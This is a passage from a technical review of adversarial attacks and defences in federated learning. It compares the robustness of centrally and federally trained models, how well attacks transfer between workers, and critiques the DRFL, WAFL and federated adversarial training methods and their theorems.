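| CIFAR-10, ResNet50, full training | 95.24% / 0.40% | 92.31% / 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, small network, equal clean accuracy | 75.06% / 1.24% | 75.09% / 3.68% |
| CIFAR-10, small network, full training | 82.41% / 0.35% | 76.83% / 3.98% |
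| ImageNet200, ResNet50, equal clean accuracy | 55.05% / 3.68% | 55.03% / 13.42% |
| ImageNet200, ResNet50, full training | 65.79% / 8.41% | 60.59% / 15.68% |

The difference in the first row is too small to be meaningful, since 0.01% and 0.05% of 10,000 test images are one image and five. The ImageNet200 difference is much larger. At equal clean accuracy, the federated model still correctly classified 24% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, compared with 7% for the central model.

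Li and colleagues say that the fully trained federated models were less accurate under attack than the centrally trained ones, and attribute this to their lower clean accuracy. Among the undefended models, the federated model was less accurate under attack only for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. In the other two cases, it was more accurate under attack even though the centrally trained model was more accurate on clean images.

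Averaging may not be the cause of the difference. Stopping at equal clean accuracy means comparing the two models at different stages of training. The small federated network made only about 60 passes over the data in its 600 rounds, while the central one made 200. The central model also used momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, while the federated one used no momentum and a rate of 0.1. This may matter little, since the two settings give steps of similar size in the long run. The comparison also has no repeated runs.

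The table also shows each model at two points in its training. Between those points, the small central network's accuracy under attack fell from 1.24% to 0.35% while its clean accuracy rose by 7 points. The 2020 federated test on MNIST showed the same pattern, but the central network was trained without averaging. On ImageNet200, accuracy under attack rose with further training for both models, so the pattern isn't universal.

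### Anomalies in electricity use

Telila, Senevirathne and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, concluded the opposite, that attacks harm federated models more. They used three years of hourly meter readings from 19 households in London, Ontario, with each household as a worker. The models classified each day as normal or anomalous from its 24 readings. The data had no labelled anomalies, so the researchers counted every recorded day as normal and created anomalies by setting one or two hourly readings to zero or raising or lowering them by 50% to 150%.

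They trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step, and a Transformer on clean data, both centrally and with FedAvg. They then perturbed every test day with $\epsilon = 0.5$. Their attack success rate is the share of test inputs whose predicted label changed.

| Model | Clean accuracy | FGSM: accuracy / success rate | PGD: accuracy / success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, central | 95.74% | 50.58% / 49.4% | 18.12% / 86.8% |
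| LSTM, federated | 91.6% | 49.79% / 52.98% | 25.63% / 78.55% |
| Transformer, central | 96.24% | 38.7% / 61.2% | 17.9% / 82.03% |
| Transformer, federated | 86.7% | 34.1% / 71.1% | 27.1% / 76.19% |

In Telila and colleagues' results, FGSM succeeded more often against the federated model than against the centrally trained one, but PGD succeeded less often. Under PGD, the success rate was 8 points lower for the federated LSTM and 6 points lower for the federated Transformer. The paper nevertheless states that both attacks succeeded more often against the federated model.

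The success rate also counts labels that the attack accidentally corrects. Let $a$ be the share of inputs that go from right to wrong and $b$ the share that go from wrong to right. The success rate is $a + b$, and the loss of accuracy is $a - b$. For the federated Transformer under FGSM,

$$a + b = 71.1, \qquad a - b = 86.7 - 34.1 = 52.6, \qquad \text{so } a \approx 61.9,\ b \approx 9.3 .$$

FGSM changed wrong predictions to correct ones on about 9% of all test inputs for the federated Transformer and 2% for the central one, which had made fewer mistakes before the attack. Among the inputs that each model originally got right, FGSM flipped 71% for the federated Transformer and 62% for the central one, so the gap between the Transformers remains. The gap between the LSTMs is small, with 52% flipped for the federated model and 49% for the central one.

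Telila and colleagues' PGD results are hard to compare with anything. Their printed algorithm takes ten steps of size $\epsilon = 0.5$ and never projects back, so it can move a reading by 5.0, ten times as far as FGSM can. Yet in their plot of one attacked day, the PGD readings stay closer to the original than the FGSM readings, which suggests that the code differed from the printed algorithm. The paper also does not give the scale of the inputs, so 0.5 could be a small or a huge change in electricity use.

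A deeper problem is that the attack may change the correct label. A slightly perturbed photo of a dog is still a photo of a dog, but here an anomaly is an unusual change in the readings. An attack that shifts all 24 readings may make a normal day anomalous, and a model that flags that day would then be correct.

The data are also limited. Telila and colleagues used their second dataset, which has 50 households, only for attacks during training. One F1 score for the federated LSTM, 25.5%, is higher than both its precision (22.47%) and its recall (23.88%). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and cannot exceed both, so at least one number in that row is wrong, and differences of a few points deserve little weight.

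### Attacks made on a different model

An attacker without the target model's weights can train a substitute and perturb inputs to fool it. The attack transfers if these inputs also fool the target. Li and colleagues measure the transfer rate on images that both models classify correctly when clean and that fool the substitute once perturbed. The rate is the share of these images that also fool the target.

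| Substitute → target | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | CIFAR-10, small network | ImageNet200, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central → central | 91.48% | 68.19% | 83.13% |
| Central → federated | 71.94% | 56.59% | 54.00% |
| Federated → central | 97.67% | 71.84% | 86.74% |
| Federated → federated | 99.83% | 76.32% | 95.60% |

The last row has the highest rate in every column, and the attacker can choose which substitute to use. The federated model looks safer when only the first two rows are compared, but the low rates in the second row mean that a central model is a poor substitute for a federated one, not that the federated model is hard to fool.

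A few workers can supply enough data for the attack. In the scenario that Li and colleagues study, malicious workers train honestly, keep their data, and later pool it to train a substitute model. With data from 20 of the 100 workers, a centrally trained ResNet50 substitute reached a transfer rate of 90%, compared with 72% for one trained on all the data. Li and colleagues suggest that more data first brings the substitute closer to the target, until the difference between central and federated training dominates. When the substitute was trained in a federated way, the rate kept rising as data was added, reaching 99%. The attackers do not need to know how the data was divided among the real workers, since random new partitions did just as well over four repetitions. With data from only one of the 100 workers, the transfer rate was still 36% once the attackers added standard image augmentation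 and started from a pretrained network.

Li and colleagues then varied the federated target and attacked it using a centrally trained substitute model. The transfer rate fell as they split the same data among more workers and as each worker held fewer classes. Other kinds of uneven data lowered the rate for ResNet50 but had no detectable effect on the small network. These results fit the idea that models trained on more divided or uneven data are less similar to a centrally trained one.

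They also found that transfer fell as the server averaged more workers per round, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.83. The same trend appeared when Krum, trimmed mean or a third method replaced the plain average. This is surprising, because one would expect averaging over more workers to bring each round closer to a step on all the data, and so to make the model more like a central one.

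The theory in the paper does not explain this. One theorem treats the error of $n$ averaged models on an adversarial input $x'$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f_n(x'))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - \bar f(x'))^2\bigr] + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar f(x') - f(x'))^2\bigr],$$

where $\bar f$ is the expected model. The second term shrinks as $n$ grows. But $f_n$ averages the models' outputs, and FedAvg averages their weights, which gives a different function when the network is nonlinear. The formula also keeps the distribution of $x'$ fixed, while an attacker with full access would choose new inputs for each averaged model.

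A second theorem gives a lower bound on how closely the gradients of the substitute and the target align. Li and colleagues find a smaller bound for federated training and infer that transfer is weaker, but a smaller lower bound only allows weaker transfer and does not imply it. The bound also has a term $\tfrac{4}{K}E^2G^2$ in its denominator, where $K$ is the number of workers averaged, $E$ is the number of local steps here, and $G$ is a limit on gradient size. Raising $K$ shrinks this term and raises the guaranteed alignment, so if the bound predicts any effect of $K$ on transfer, it is the opposite of the effect found in the experiment.

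### Workers attacking one another

In plain FedAvg all workers end up with the same model, so a worker that wants to fool another worker's spam filter can test its messages on its own copy. Kim, Madaan and colleagues measured what happens when the models differ in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022). They split CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 workers and compared three ways of training: FedAvg, purely local training, and FedEM, in which each worker mixes three jointly trained models in proportions that suit its own data. Every worker then attacked every other worker with ten steps of PGD. An outside attacker used a separate FedAvg model with different random starting weights.

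| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, attack by another worker | Accuracy, attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Local only | 38% | 33% | 38% |

Hiding FedAvg's weights from the outsider helped it very little, which agrees with the near-perfect transfer between federated models that Li and colleagues found. Hiding the weights helped more on the two other datasets, where FedAvg's accuracy against outsiders was 13% on celebrity photos and 25% on fake-news detection, compared with 0% on both against insiders.

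The local models lost little accuracy under attack, but their clean accuracy was already low. The two accuracies also come from different inputs, since clean accuracy uses the victim's own data and accuracy under attack uses the attacker's, which contain a different mix of classes when the split is uneven. The attack budget was large as well. It limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 4.5, which is about 21/255 per value if the inputs run from 0 to 1 and the perturbation is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

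*Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) reports that FedAvg produces more robust models than local training does, which appears to contradict Kim and colleagues' result. But it measures robustness with randomized smoothing, in which a model classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. A clear enough majority guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change the vote's outcome, whatever the attacker knows. Kim and colleagues instead measured how well an attacker can use one worker's model to build attacks on another's. A local model can be easy to fool for an attacker who has it and still withstand attacks built on a different model.

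How different do two workers' models have to be? Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, try to answer this from the workers' data. They study FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that adds a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|w - w_t\|^2$ to each worker's loss to keep its model near the shared one. An attacker $A$ and a victim $V$ start a round with the same weights and take $m$ local steps. The difference between their losses on an adversarial input is then at most

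$$\iota\,\eta\, D \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\, G_l, \qquad D = \sum_{c}\bigl|p_V(c) - p_A(c)\bigr|, \qquad b = 1 - \eta\mu + \eta\gamma .$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in a worker's data, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G_l$ is a limit on the gradient at each step. The constants $\iota$ and $\gamma$ limit how fast the loss and its gradient can change with the weights. $D$ ranges from 0 for two workers with the same mix of classes to 2 for two with no class in common. Setting $\mu = 0$ gives plain FedAvg. A stronger penalty $\mu$ makes $b$ smaller and keeps the models closer, so the penalty that steadies FedProx on uneven data may also help attacks spread.

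The formula above corrects two errors in the printed theorem. The printed version adds the last sum, but the proof multiplies by it. It also omits the absolute values in $D$, without which $D$ is zero for any two workers because each worker's shares add up to 1. Even the corrected bound does not account for differences between the images held by two workers with the same mix of classes.

In the experiments, attack success fell steeply as the distance between two models' weights grew, and the gap in transfer grew with $D$, with rank correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other. But this made no practical difference, because accuracy under attack without a defence was below 1% in every test, with both even and uneven data. Xiong and colleagues' models had trained separately for only one to three local epochs since the last average, so they apparently still worked as substitutes,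 whereas Kim and colleagues' local models had never shared anything.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Li and colleagues attacked federated ResNet50 models that had about 90% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell to 0.05% when the attacker had the model's weights, 0.15% when the attacker had another federated model, and 24.28% when the attacker had a centrally trained one. Someone who saw only the 24.28% figure would think that federated training offers real protection.

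Uneven data across workers can change a shared model, but an insider still has an exact copy of it. If workers keep their own models instead, uneven data make those models differ more, so attacks between them are less reliable. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that FedEM resisted insiders less well when the data were more even. The number of workers also affects how much data each attacker holds. With ten workers, a single attacker has a tenth of the data, and Li and colleagues got a transfer rate above 60% using only that tenth.

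Differences in clean accuracy are harder to correct for. The central Transformer in the energy study was almost 10 points more accurate than the federated one, and error under attack includes inputs that a model gets wrong even without an attack. Counting only the inputs that each model got right before the attack removes those errors, but the less accurate model's correct answers may be mostly easy cases. Stopping training at the same clean accuracy for both models avoids this problem but creates the mismatch in training described above.

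A cleaner test would start with one full-batch step per worker per round, where FedAvg matches central training. It would then increase the number of local steps, keep the optimizer and data fixed, and attack each model at several perturbation sizes small enough that the model still classifies some images correctly. Any difference between the models would come from local training and averaging.

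## Training against the worst nearby data distribution

If ordinary training on clean data makes a model fragile with or without averaging, a defence has to change what the workers minimize. Distributionally robust federated learning (DRFL) minimizes the loss on the worst data distribution within a set distance of the workers' data. It did better than plain federated averaging in the 2020 round-by-round test. The mathematics behind the method is sound, but in the algorithm as printed, the parameters that control the distance never affect the model, so the algorithm reduces to a form of adversarial training.

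### Distance as a transport cost

The Wasserstein distance measures how cheaply one distribution can turn into another if moving probability has a cost. Let $c(z, z')$ be the cost of moving one unit of probability from $z$ to $z'$. A transport plan $\pi$ fixes how much goes from each point of $P$ to each point of $Q$, and the cheapest plan gives

$$W_c(P, Q) = \inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\bigl[c(z, z')\bigr].$$

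Suppose the training distribution puts probability one half on each of the inputs 0 and 1, and a second distribution puts one half on each of 0.3 and 1.1. Let the transport cost be the squared distance. Moving 0 to 0.3 and 1 to 1.1 has an average cost of $\tfrac12(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.05$. Moving 0 to 1.1 and 1 to 0.3 has an average cost of $\tfrac12(1.21 + 0.49) = 0.85$. Plans that split each input's probability between the two destinations have average costs between these values, so $W_c = 0.05$. Its square root, about 0.22, is the Wasserstein distance of order 2.

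The Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution $P$ with $W_c(P, \hat P) \le \rho$, where $\hat P$ is the distribution of the training data. Sadeghi and colleagues bound $W_c$ itself, so with a squared cost their $\rho$ is a squared distance.

FGSM and PGD limit how far each input can move, whereas the ball limits only the average. With $\rho = 0.01$, an adversary may move every input by 0.1, a quarter of them by 0.2, or one in a hundred by 1. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Generalization of Wasserstein Robust Federated Learning* that the ball also includes everything a fixed limit per input allows, because if no input moves further than $\epsilon$, the average distance can't exceed $\epsilon$ either.

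For images, a per-pixel limit has to be converted to a squared distance before it can be compared with the ball's radius $\rho$. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 moves it a squared Euclidean distance of $784 \times 0.01 = 7.84$. Sadeghi and colleagues set $\rho = 25$ in their main tests, so if they measured distance this way, the ball easily covered a per-pixel limit of 0.1.

### Replacing the ball with a price

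The training problem is

$$\min_w\ \sup_{P:\ W_c(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\bigl[\ell(w; z)\bigr] + r(w),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $r$ an optional penalty on the weights. The maximization runs over infinitely many distributions, which makes it hopeless to solve directly. Duality replaces the limit $\rho$ with a price $\gamma \ge 0$ per unit of transport cost.

Take any $P$ in the ball and the cheapest plan that moves the training data to it. The average cost is at most $\rho$, so adding $\gamma(\rho - c)$ to the loss cannot lower its average:

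$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(w;\zeta)] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\ell(w;\zeta) + \gamma(\rho - c(z,\zeta))\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\hat P}\Bigl[\sup_\zeta\bigl\{\ell(w;\zeta) + \gamma(\rho - c(z,\zeta))\bigr\}\Bigr].$$

On the right, nothing links the examples any more, and each training example $z$ has its own search for the worst replacement $\zeta$. Every price gives an upper bound. A known strong-duality theorem adds that the lowest of these bounds is exact:

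$$\sup_{P:\ W_c(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(w;z)] = \inf_{\gamma\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\hat P}\Bigl[\sup_\zeta \psi(w,\gamma,\zeta;z)\Bigr], \qquad \psi = \ell(w;\zeta) + \gamma(\rho - c(z,\zeta)).$$

The function $\psi$ is the perturbed loss.

In the two-input example, suppose that moving the first input to the right raises its loss by 3 per unit of distance, and moving the second raises its loss by 1. At price $\gamma$, a move of $\delta$ gains $3\delta - \gamma\delta^2$ for the first input, which is largest at $\delta = 3/(2\gamma)$. For the second, the best move is $1/(2\gamma)$. The bound on the increase in average loss is then

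$$\gamma\rho + \tfrac12\left(\frac{9}{4\gamma} + \frac{1}{4\gamma}\right) = \gamma\rho + \frac{5}{4\gamma}.$$

With $\rho = 0.05$, it reaches its minimum of 0.5 at $\gamma = 5$. The inputs move by 0.3 and 0.1, which gives the second distribution in the transport example and reaches the limit of $\rho = 0.05$. An adversary who has to move both inputs equally far under the same limit can move each by 0.22 and raises the loss by only 0.45.

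The penalty $\gamma$ also has to be large enough. If the loss grows like $4\delta^2$ and $\gamma$ is 3, the loss grows faster than the penalty of $3\delta^2$, so moving the input further always increases the objective and no finite worst input exists. To rule this out, the paper restricts $\gamma$ to values above some $\gamma_0$, chosen so that $\psi$ is strongly concave in $\zeta$. For a squared-distance penalty, this means $2\gamma_0 > L_{zz}$, where $L_{zz}$ bounds how fast the loss's gradient with respect to the input can change.

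This restriction limits the radius that the method can handle. In the two-input example, the best $\gamma$ is $\sqrt{5/(4\rho)}$, so a floor of $\gamma_0 = 10$ corresponds to a radius of 0.0125. Raising $\rho$ to 0.05 makes no difference because $\gamma$ stays at 10, the inputs still move by 0.15 and 0.05, and the extra term $\gamma_0\rho$ is a constant that doesn't affect the weights.

### One round of DRFL

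DRFL's formulation requires a single distribution $P$ whose transport costs to all workers' datasets add up to at most $\rho$, but such a distribution may not exist. For example, if worker 1 holds only the input 0 and worker 2 only the input 1, the two squared distances add up to at least 0.5 for any $P$, so no distribution qualifies when $\rho = 0.05$. To get a federated algorithm, the paper replaces this formulation with a sum of separate maximizations over each worker's examples, which avoids this difficulty. The paper calls the two equivalent, citing the duality theorem for a single ball, but the sum is the dual of a different problem, in which $P$ must lie in a ball around the pooled data of all workers. That problem is probably more useful, and it is the one the algorithm addresses.

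A round then goes as follows:

1. The server sends the weights $w_t$ and the price $\gamma_t$.
2. Each worker draws a minibatch and moves every input by one gradient-ascent step on the perturbed loss, $\zeta = z + \eta\,\nabla_\zeta\psi(w_t,\gamma_t,\zeta;z)\big|_{\zeta=z}$.
3. At the moved inputs, the worker computes two gradients: $\nabla_w \ell(w_t;\zeta)$ for the weights and $\rho - c(z,\zeta)$ for the price. It averages both over the minibatch and sends them to the server.
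4. The server averages what the workers send and takes one descent step on $w$ and $\gamma$. A proximal step then accounts for the penalty $r$ and returns $\gamma$ to $\gamma_0$ if it has fallen below.

(In the formula, $z$ includes the label. A class label cannot move by a small step, so presumably only the image moves.)

Each client sends only one number in addition to the gradient for the weights. If the inputs moved farther on average than allowed, $\rho - c$ is negative and the server raises the penalty for moving them; if they moved less, it lowers the penalty.

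This was meant to improve on the method of Sinha and colleagues, who fix $\gamma$ in advance and drop $\rho$. Sadeghi and colleagues object that the user must then try many values of $\gamma$ for every application, and that the chosen value need not be optimal for any particular radius. With DRFL the user chooses $\rho$, which at least has a direct meaning as a distance, but must still choose $\gamma_0$ and the step size $\eta$. If $\gamma$ ends up at $\gamma_0$, the exact DRFL problem is the same as the one that Sinha and colleagues solve with $\gamma = \gamma_0$.

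### Why the price has no effect

In step 2, the worker computes the gradient of $\psi$ at $\zeta = z$, before the input has moved. The transport cost is zero there, which is its minimum, so its gradient is zero as well:

$$\nabla_\zeta\psi\big|_{\zeta=z} = \nabla_z\ell(w_t;z) - \gamma_t\,\nabla_\zeta c(z,\zeta)\big|_{\zeta=z} = \nabla_z\ell(w_t;z).$$

The variable $\gamma$ has dropped out, and it does not appear in the gradient for the weights either, since $\gamma(\rho - c)$ does not depend on $w$. DRFL as printed therefore produces the same sequence of models for every $\rho$ and every starting value of $\gamma$. The server keeps updating $\gamma$, but the result never affects the model. This holds for all the squared-norm costs the paper suggests.

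The table shows what happens in the two-input example with $\rho = 0.05$, for any value of $\gamma$.

| Step size $\eta$ | Moves of the two inputs | Average cost | What happens to $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 and 0.02 | 0.002 | falls until it reaches $\gamma_0$ |
| 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.05 | stays the same |
| 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.2 | rises without end |

Only the middle row gives the worst distribution in the ball, because there $\eta$ happens to equal $1/(2\gamma)$ at the optimal $\gamma$. The step size now controls the size of the perturbation in place of the radius. The paper's tests used $\eta = 0.02$, so with the squared Euclidean cost and $\rho = 25$, one step would reach the allowed cost only if the gradient had a length of 250.

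This reduces DRFL to federated adversarial training with one-step perturbations, which differ from FGSM's only in using the gradient itself instead of its sign. Inputs with large gradients move far, while inputs that the model already classifies very confidently hardly move. As training succeeds, the model classifies more inputs confidently and the perturbations shrink. In the exact problem, the penalty on moving inputs would fall to compensate, at least down to $\gamma_0$, and the average transport cost would stay at $\rho$.

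The penalty for moving the input would affect the result if there were a second ascent step, because the input would then have left $z$ and the penalty would pull it back. The code may well have taken more than one step, but the printed algorithm takes one, and the paper presents this as an advantage because it saves computation. Its justification is that the worst input changes only a little when the weights do. That would be a good reason to start from the previous round's perturbed input, but DRFL starts from the original input every time.

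Unless the code differed from the algorithm, DRFL's lower error under attack in the 2020 comparison is not evidence for the Wasserstein ball.

### What the convergence theorems cover

The paper proves convergence for two centrally trained versions of the method. Algorithm 1 searches for each worst input until it is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, and Algorithm 2 takes a single ascent step, as DRFL does. Both theorems bound the distance from zero to the (sub)gradients of the robust objective $F$, which is zero at a stationary point. With the constants collected, after $T$ steps they are

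$$\text{Theorem 1: } \frac{C_1}{T} + C_2\sigma^2 + C_3\,\varepsilon, \qquad\qquad \text{Theorem 2: } \frac{C_4}{T+1} + \frac{C_5 + 4\sigma^2}{M},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient estimates and $M$ the batch size. These are bounds on the expected squared distance.

Only the first term in each shrinks with more training. In Theorem 1, though, a few more ascent steps can reduce $\varepsilon$, because the number needed grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

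I would not rely on the part of Theorem 2's bound in which a larger batch reduces the error from stopping after one ascent step (part of $C_5$). The proof divides this error by $M$ on the grounds that the examples are independent, but averaging independent errors only helps if they are zero on average. These errors are not, because a single short step falls short on every example. In the first row of the table, both inputs cover a fifth of the distance they should, and adding more such inputs would not reduce the average error.

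Both theorems also need a loss whose gradient changes smoothly. The networks in the paper's tests use ReLU units, whose gradient jumps. According to an appendix, the loss is then not continuously differentiable, but in practice training rarely lands on the points where this happens. But an input only has to cross such a point as it moves. The gradient can then jump over an arbitrarily small distance, so no finite $L_{zz}$ exists and no $\gamma_0$ is large enough.

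Neither theorem covers DRFL, and Sadeghi's thesis also claims convergence guarantees only for the two central algorithms. This gap matters less than the others because DRFL workers take no local training steps, so with equal amounts of data and all workers taking part, DRFL is nearly Algorithm 2 with a larger batch. Even a perfect convergence theorem would show only that training settles down, and would not bound the model's error under attack.

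### WAFL: the same ball with local training

WAFL, the method that Nguyen, Le and colleagues proposed in 2022, puts the ball explicitly around a weighted mixture of the workers' data, $\hat P_\lambda = \sum_k \lambda_k \hat P_k$, usually with $\lambda_k = n_k/n$ as in FedAvg:

$$\min_w\ \sup_{Q:\ W_2(Q,\hat P_\lambda)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\bigl[\ell(w;z)\bigr].$$

Here $\rho$ is a distance, not a squared distance. WAFL sets $\gamma$ by hand to a value above $L_{zz}$, as Sinha and colleagues do. Each worker searches for the worst inputs with several ascent steps, so $\gamma$ does affect them, and then takes several local training steps on the inputs it finds. The server then averages the weights. WAFL is therefore FedAvg with a different loss, whereas DRFL averages gradients after every minibatch.

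Nguyen and colleagues prove that the loss WAFL minimizes, averaged over the course of training, approaches its lowest possible value as the number of rounds grows. That value can be well above zero. The proof requires a convex loss, a small enough learning rate, and all workers taking part in every round. The result is stronger than the DRFL paper's, but it also assumes that the workers find the worst inputs exactly.

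Their main theoretical result is a bound on excess risk, which is a model's expected loss on a distribution minus that of the best available model for the same distribution. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the trained model's excess risk on every $Q$ in the ball is at most

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\left[\frac{48\,\mathcal{C}}{\sqrt{n_k}} + 2M_\ell\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2K/\delta)}{n_k}}\right] + \varepsilon + 2L_z\rho + |\gamma - \gamma^*|\rho^2.$$

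Here, $\mathcal{C}$ measures how rich the class of models is, $M_\ell$ is an upper bound on the loss, $K$ is the number of workers, and $\varepsilon$ is how far training stopped from the optimum. $L_z$ is the most the loss can change per unit of distance in the input, and $\gamma^*$ is the optimal penalty multiplier. The first part shrinks as workers get more data, but the last two terms do not.

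The bound gives no reason to prefer WAFL to FedAvg. If the loss changes by at most $L_z$ per unit of distance, then moving from the training distribution to any $Q$ within $\rho$ changes a model's expected loss by at most $L_z\rho$, and the best achievable loss by at most the same amount. The excess risk of any model therefore rises by at most $2L_z\rho$, so FedAvg has the same kind of bound without the last term.

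The size of the bound is also discouraging. A perturbation of 0.3 in every MNIST pixel has a Euclidean length of $0.3 \times 28 = 8.4$, so a ball that covers it adds $16.8\,L_z$ to the bound. A model that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, so the bound is useful at this radius only if $L_z$ is below about 0.14. Models with such a small $L_z$ are hard to attack however they were trained.

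### WAFL's tests with attacked workers

Nguyen and colleagues tested WAFL on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST, they trained a logistic regression with 100 workers, each holding two digits. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network with 20 workers, each holding three classes. Ten workers took part in each of 200 rounds. Between 20% and 80% of the workers were "attacked clients".

The paper describes the shift as PGD applied to the workers' held-out test images, with training unchanged. The experiment thus measures error on a mixture of clean and perturbed test images, although the setting's name suggests that workers train on perturbed data and the paper compares it to poisoning. The attack used 40 steps and a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and 10 steps and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

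With 80% of the workers attacked, WAFL kept over 50% accuracy on MNIST and nearly 45% on CIFAR-10. If all workers count equally, the clean ones can contribute at most 20 percentage points to these averages. The accuracy on perturbed images must then have been at least $(50 - 20)/0.8 = 37.5\%$ on MNIST and roughly 31% on CIFAR-10. FedAvg lost the most accuracy of all the methods.

The closest competitors were two versions of federated adversarial training, in which workers perturb their training images with PGD or FGSM. Two methods that instead give more weight to workers with a high loss did much worse. These methods prepare a model for a different mix of workers, which helps little when the pixels change.

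WAFL's lead over adversarial training is less certain than its lead over FedAvg. The researchers tried several values of $\gamma$ under attack before settling on 0.5 for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10, and they describe only a training and a test split, so they may have tuned $\gamma$ on the test data. The adversarial-training baselines used the same budget as the attack. A fair comparison would tune that budget too, especially since a smaller budget may do better on a test that mixes clean and perturbed images.

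The budgets may also be smaller than they look. The paper states that the datasets were standardized. If this means dividing pixel values by their standard deviation (about 0.31 for MNIST on a scale from 0 to 1), the budget of 0.3 was about 9% of the original pixel range.

### Shifts that no attacker designed

Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Federated Learning*, consider a narrower class of perturbations. Devices distort images in different ways, and the paper models each device's distortion as an affine shift that turns an input $x$ into $Ax + b$, where the matrix $A$ and vector $b$ are specific to the device. For example, a camera might make every picture darker. Their method, FLRA, trains the shared model against such shifts.

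An affine shift is much less flexible than FGSM or PGD, which compute a new perturbation for each image. In the two-class example from the theory of rising error, an attack of 0.03 per feature raised the fully trained model's error from 0.23% to 25% by moving each input towards the wrong class. A device that adds the same vector to every input can do this to only one class. It moves the other class further from the boundary, so the overall error is about 13%. With balanced classes, subtracting the average input would undo the shift completely, while an FGSM attack in this example would leave the average unchanged.

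Affine shifts can still be large, and they occur without an attacker. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that one such shift significantly reduced accuracy for a new user, and that FLRA did significantly better than standard federated learning and adversarial training. This is plausible because training against small changes to each pixel does not prepare a model for a much darker image. For the same reason, FLRA's advantage over adversarial training may not carry over to PGD attacks.

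WAFL's tests on natural shifts suggest that the weights used in averaging can also cause poor results. In one test, Nguyen and colleagues trained on two sets of digit images, USPS and SVHN, and tested on a third, MNIST. FedAvg reached 16.1% accuracy when the server weighted workers by how much data they had and 52.1% when it weighted them equally, while WAFL reached 58.1%. SVHN has almost nine times as many training images as USPS and looks much less like MNIST, so weighting by data gave most of the weight to the less useful source. WAFL chose its weights by comparing the sources with data from the target, which neither version of FedAvg used. Equal weighting alone accounts for 36 of the 42 points between FedAvg's lower result and WAFL's, and WAFL's better choice of weights may account for some of the remaining six.

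## Trials of adversarial training across workers

DRFL and WAFL both have workers train on perturbed inputs, but researchers have more often tested a simpler method: each worker runs ordinary adversarial training on its own data, and the server averages the resulting models. With evenly divided data, the shared model usually ends up nearly as resistant to PGD as a centrally trained one. It loses much of that resistance when the workers hold different classes, and newer methods have recovered only part of it.

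### Adversarial training inside a round

A round starts and ends as in FedAvg. In between, worker $k$ goes through its data in minibatches. In each minibatch of $N$ images, it runs PGD on a share $r$ of them against its own current weights $w_k$, keeps the correct labels, and takes a descent step with the gradient

$$\frac1N\Bigl[\,\sum_{i\le rN}\nabla_w L(w_k,x_i^{\text{adv}},y_i)+\sum_{i>rN}\nabla_w L(w_k,x_i,y_i)\Bigr].$$

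The weights then change, so the worker computes new perturbations for the next minibatch.

If every worker takes a single full-batch step, the average again equals a step on the pooled data, because all workers attack the same weights $w_t$. With more local steps, the workers attack different weights and so compute different perturbations, which is another cause of drift between their models.

The method requires a lot of computation. One PGD step takes about as much as one training step, so $s$ attack steps on a share $r$ of the images multiply the computation by roughly $1 + rs$. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2026), in *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers*, perturbed half of the images with seven steps. The formula gives a factor of 4.5, the same as the overhead they report. Forty steps on 80% of the images would give a factor of 33.

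Averaging adversarially trained models can work well, at least with IID data. Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, repeated the averaging test of McMahan and colleagues with two workers that started from the same weights and ran adversarial training on separate parts of CIFAR-10. The averaged model had a much lower loss on the whole training set than either worker's model, on both clean and perturbed images.

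### Fifty-one workers with equal shares

Some of the earliest trials appear in *FAT*, a 2020 paper by Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues. They split each dataset equally among 51 honest workers, all of whom took part in every round, and perturbed half of each minibatch.

| Dataset | Budget and PGD steps | Central: clean / under attack | Federated: clean / under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3, 40 steps | 99.15% / 92.76% | 99.09% / 90.92% |
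| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15, 15 steps | 89.33% / 80.35% | 88.67% / 69.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 10 steps | 75.20% / 38.58% | 70.29% / 35.59% |

The small gap on MNIST could be chance. With a trimmed mean instead of the plain average, and still no hostile workers, accuracy under attack was 92.82%, slightly above the central result.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the workers sent their weights to the server after a single batch of 64 images. They could hardly drift apart in that time, so drift can hardly explain the loss of 11 points on Fashion-MNIST. One remaining difference from a step on pooled data is that the optimizer, Adam, rescales each worker's gradient before the server averages the weights.

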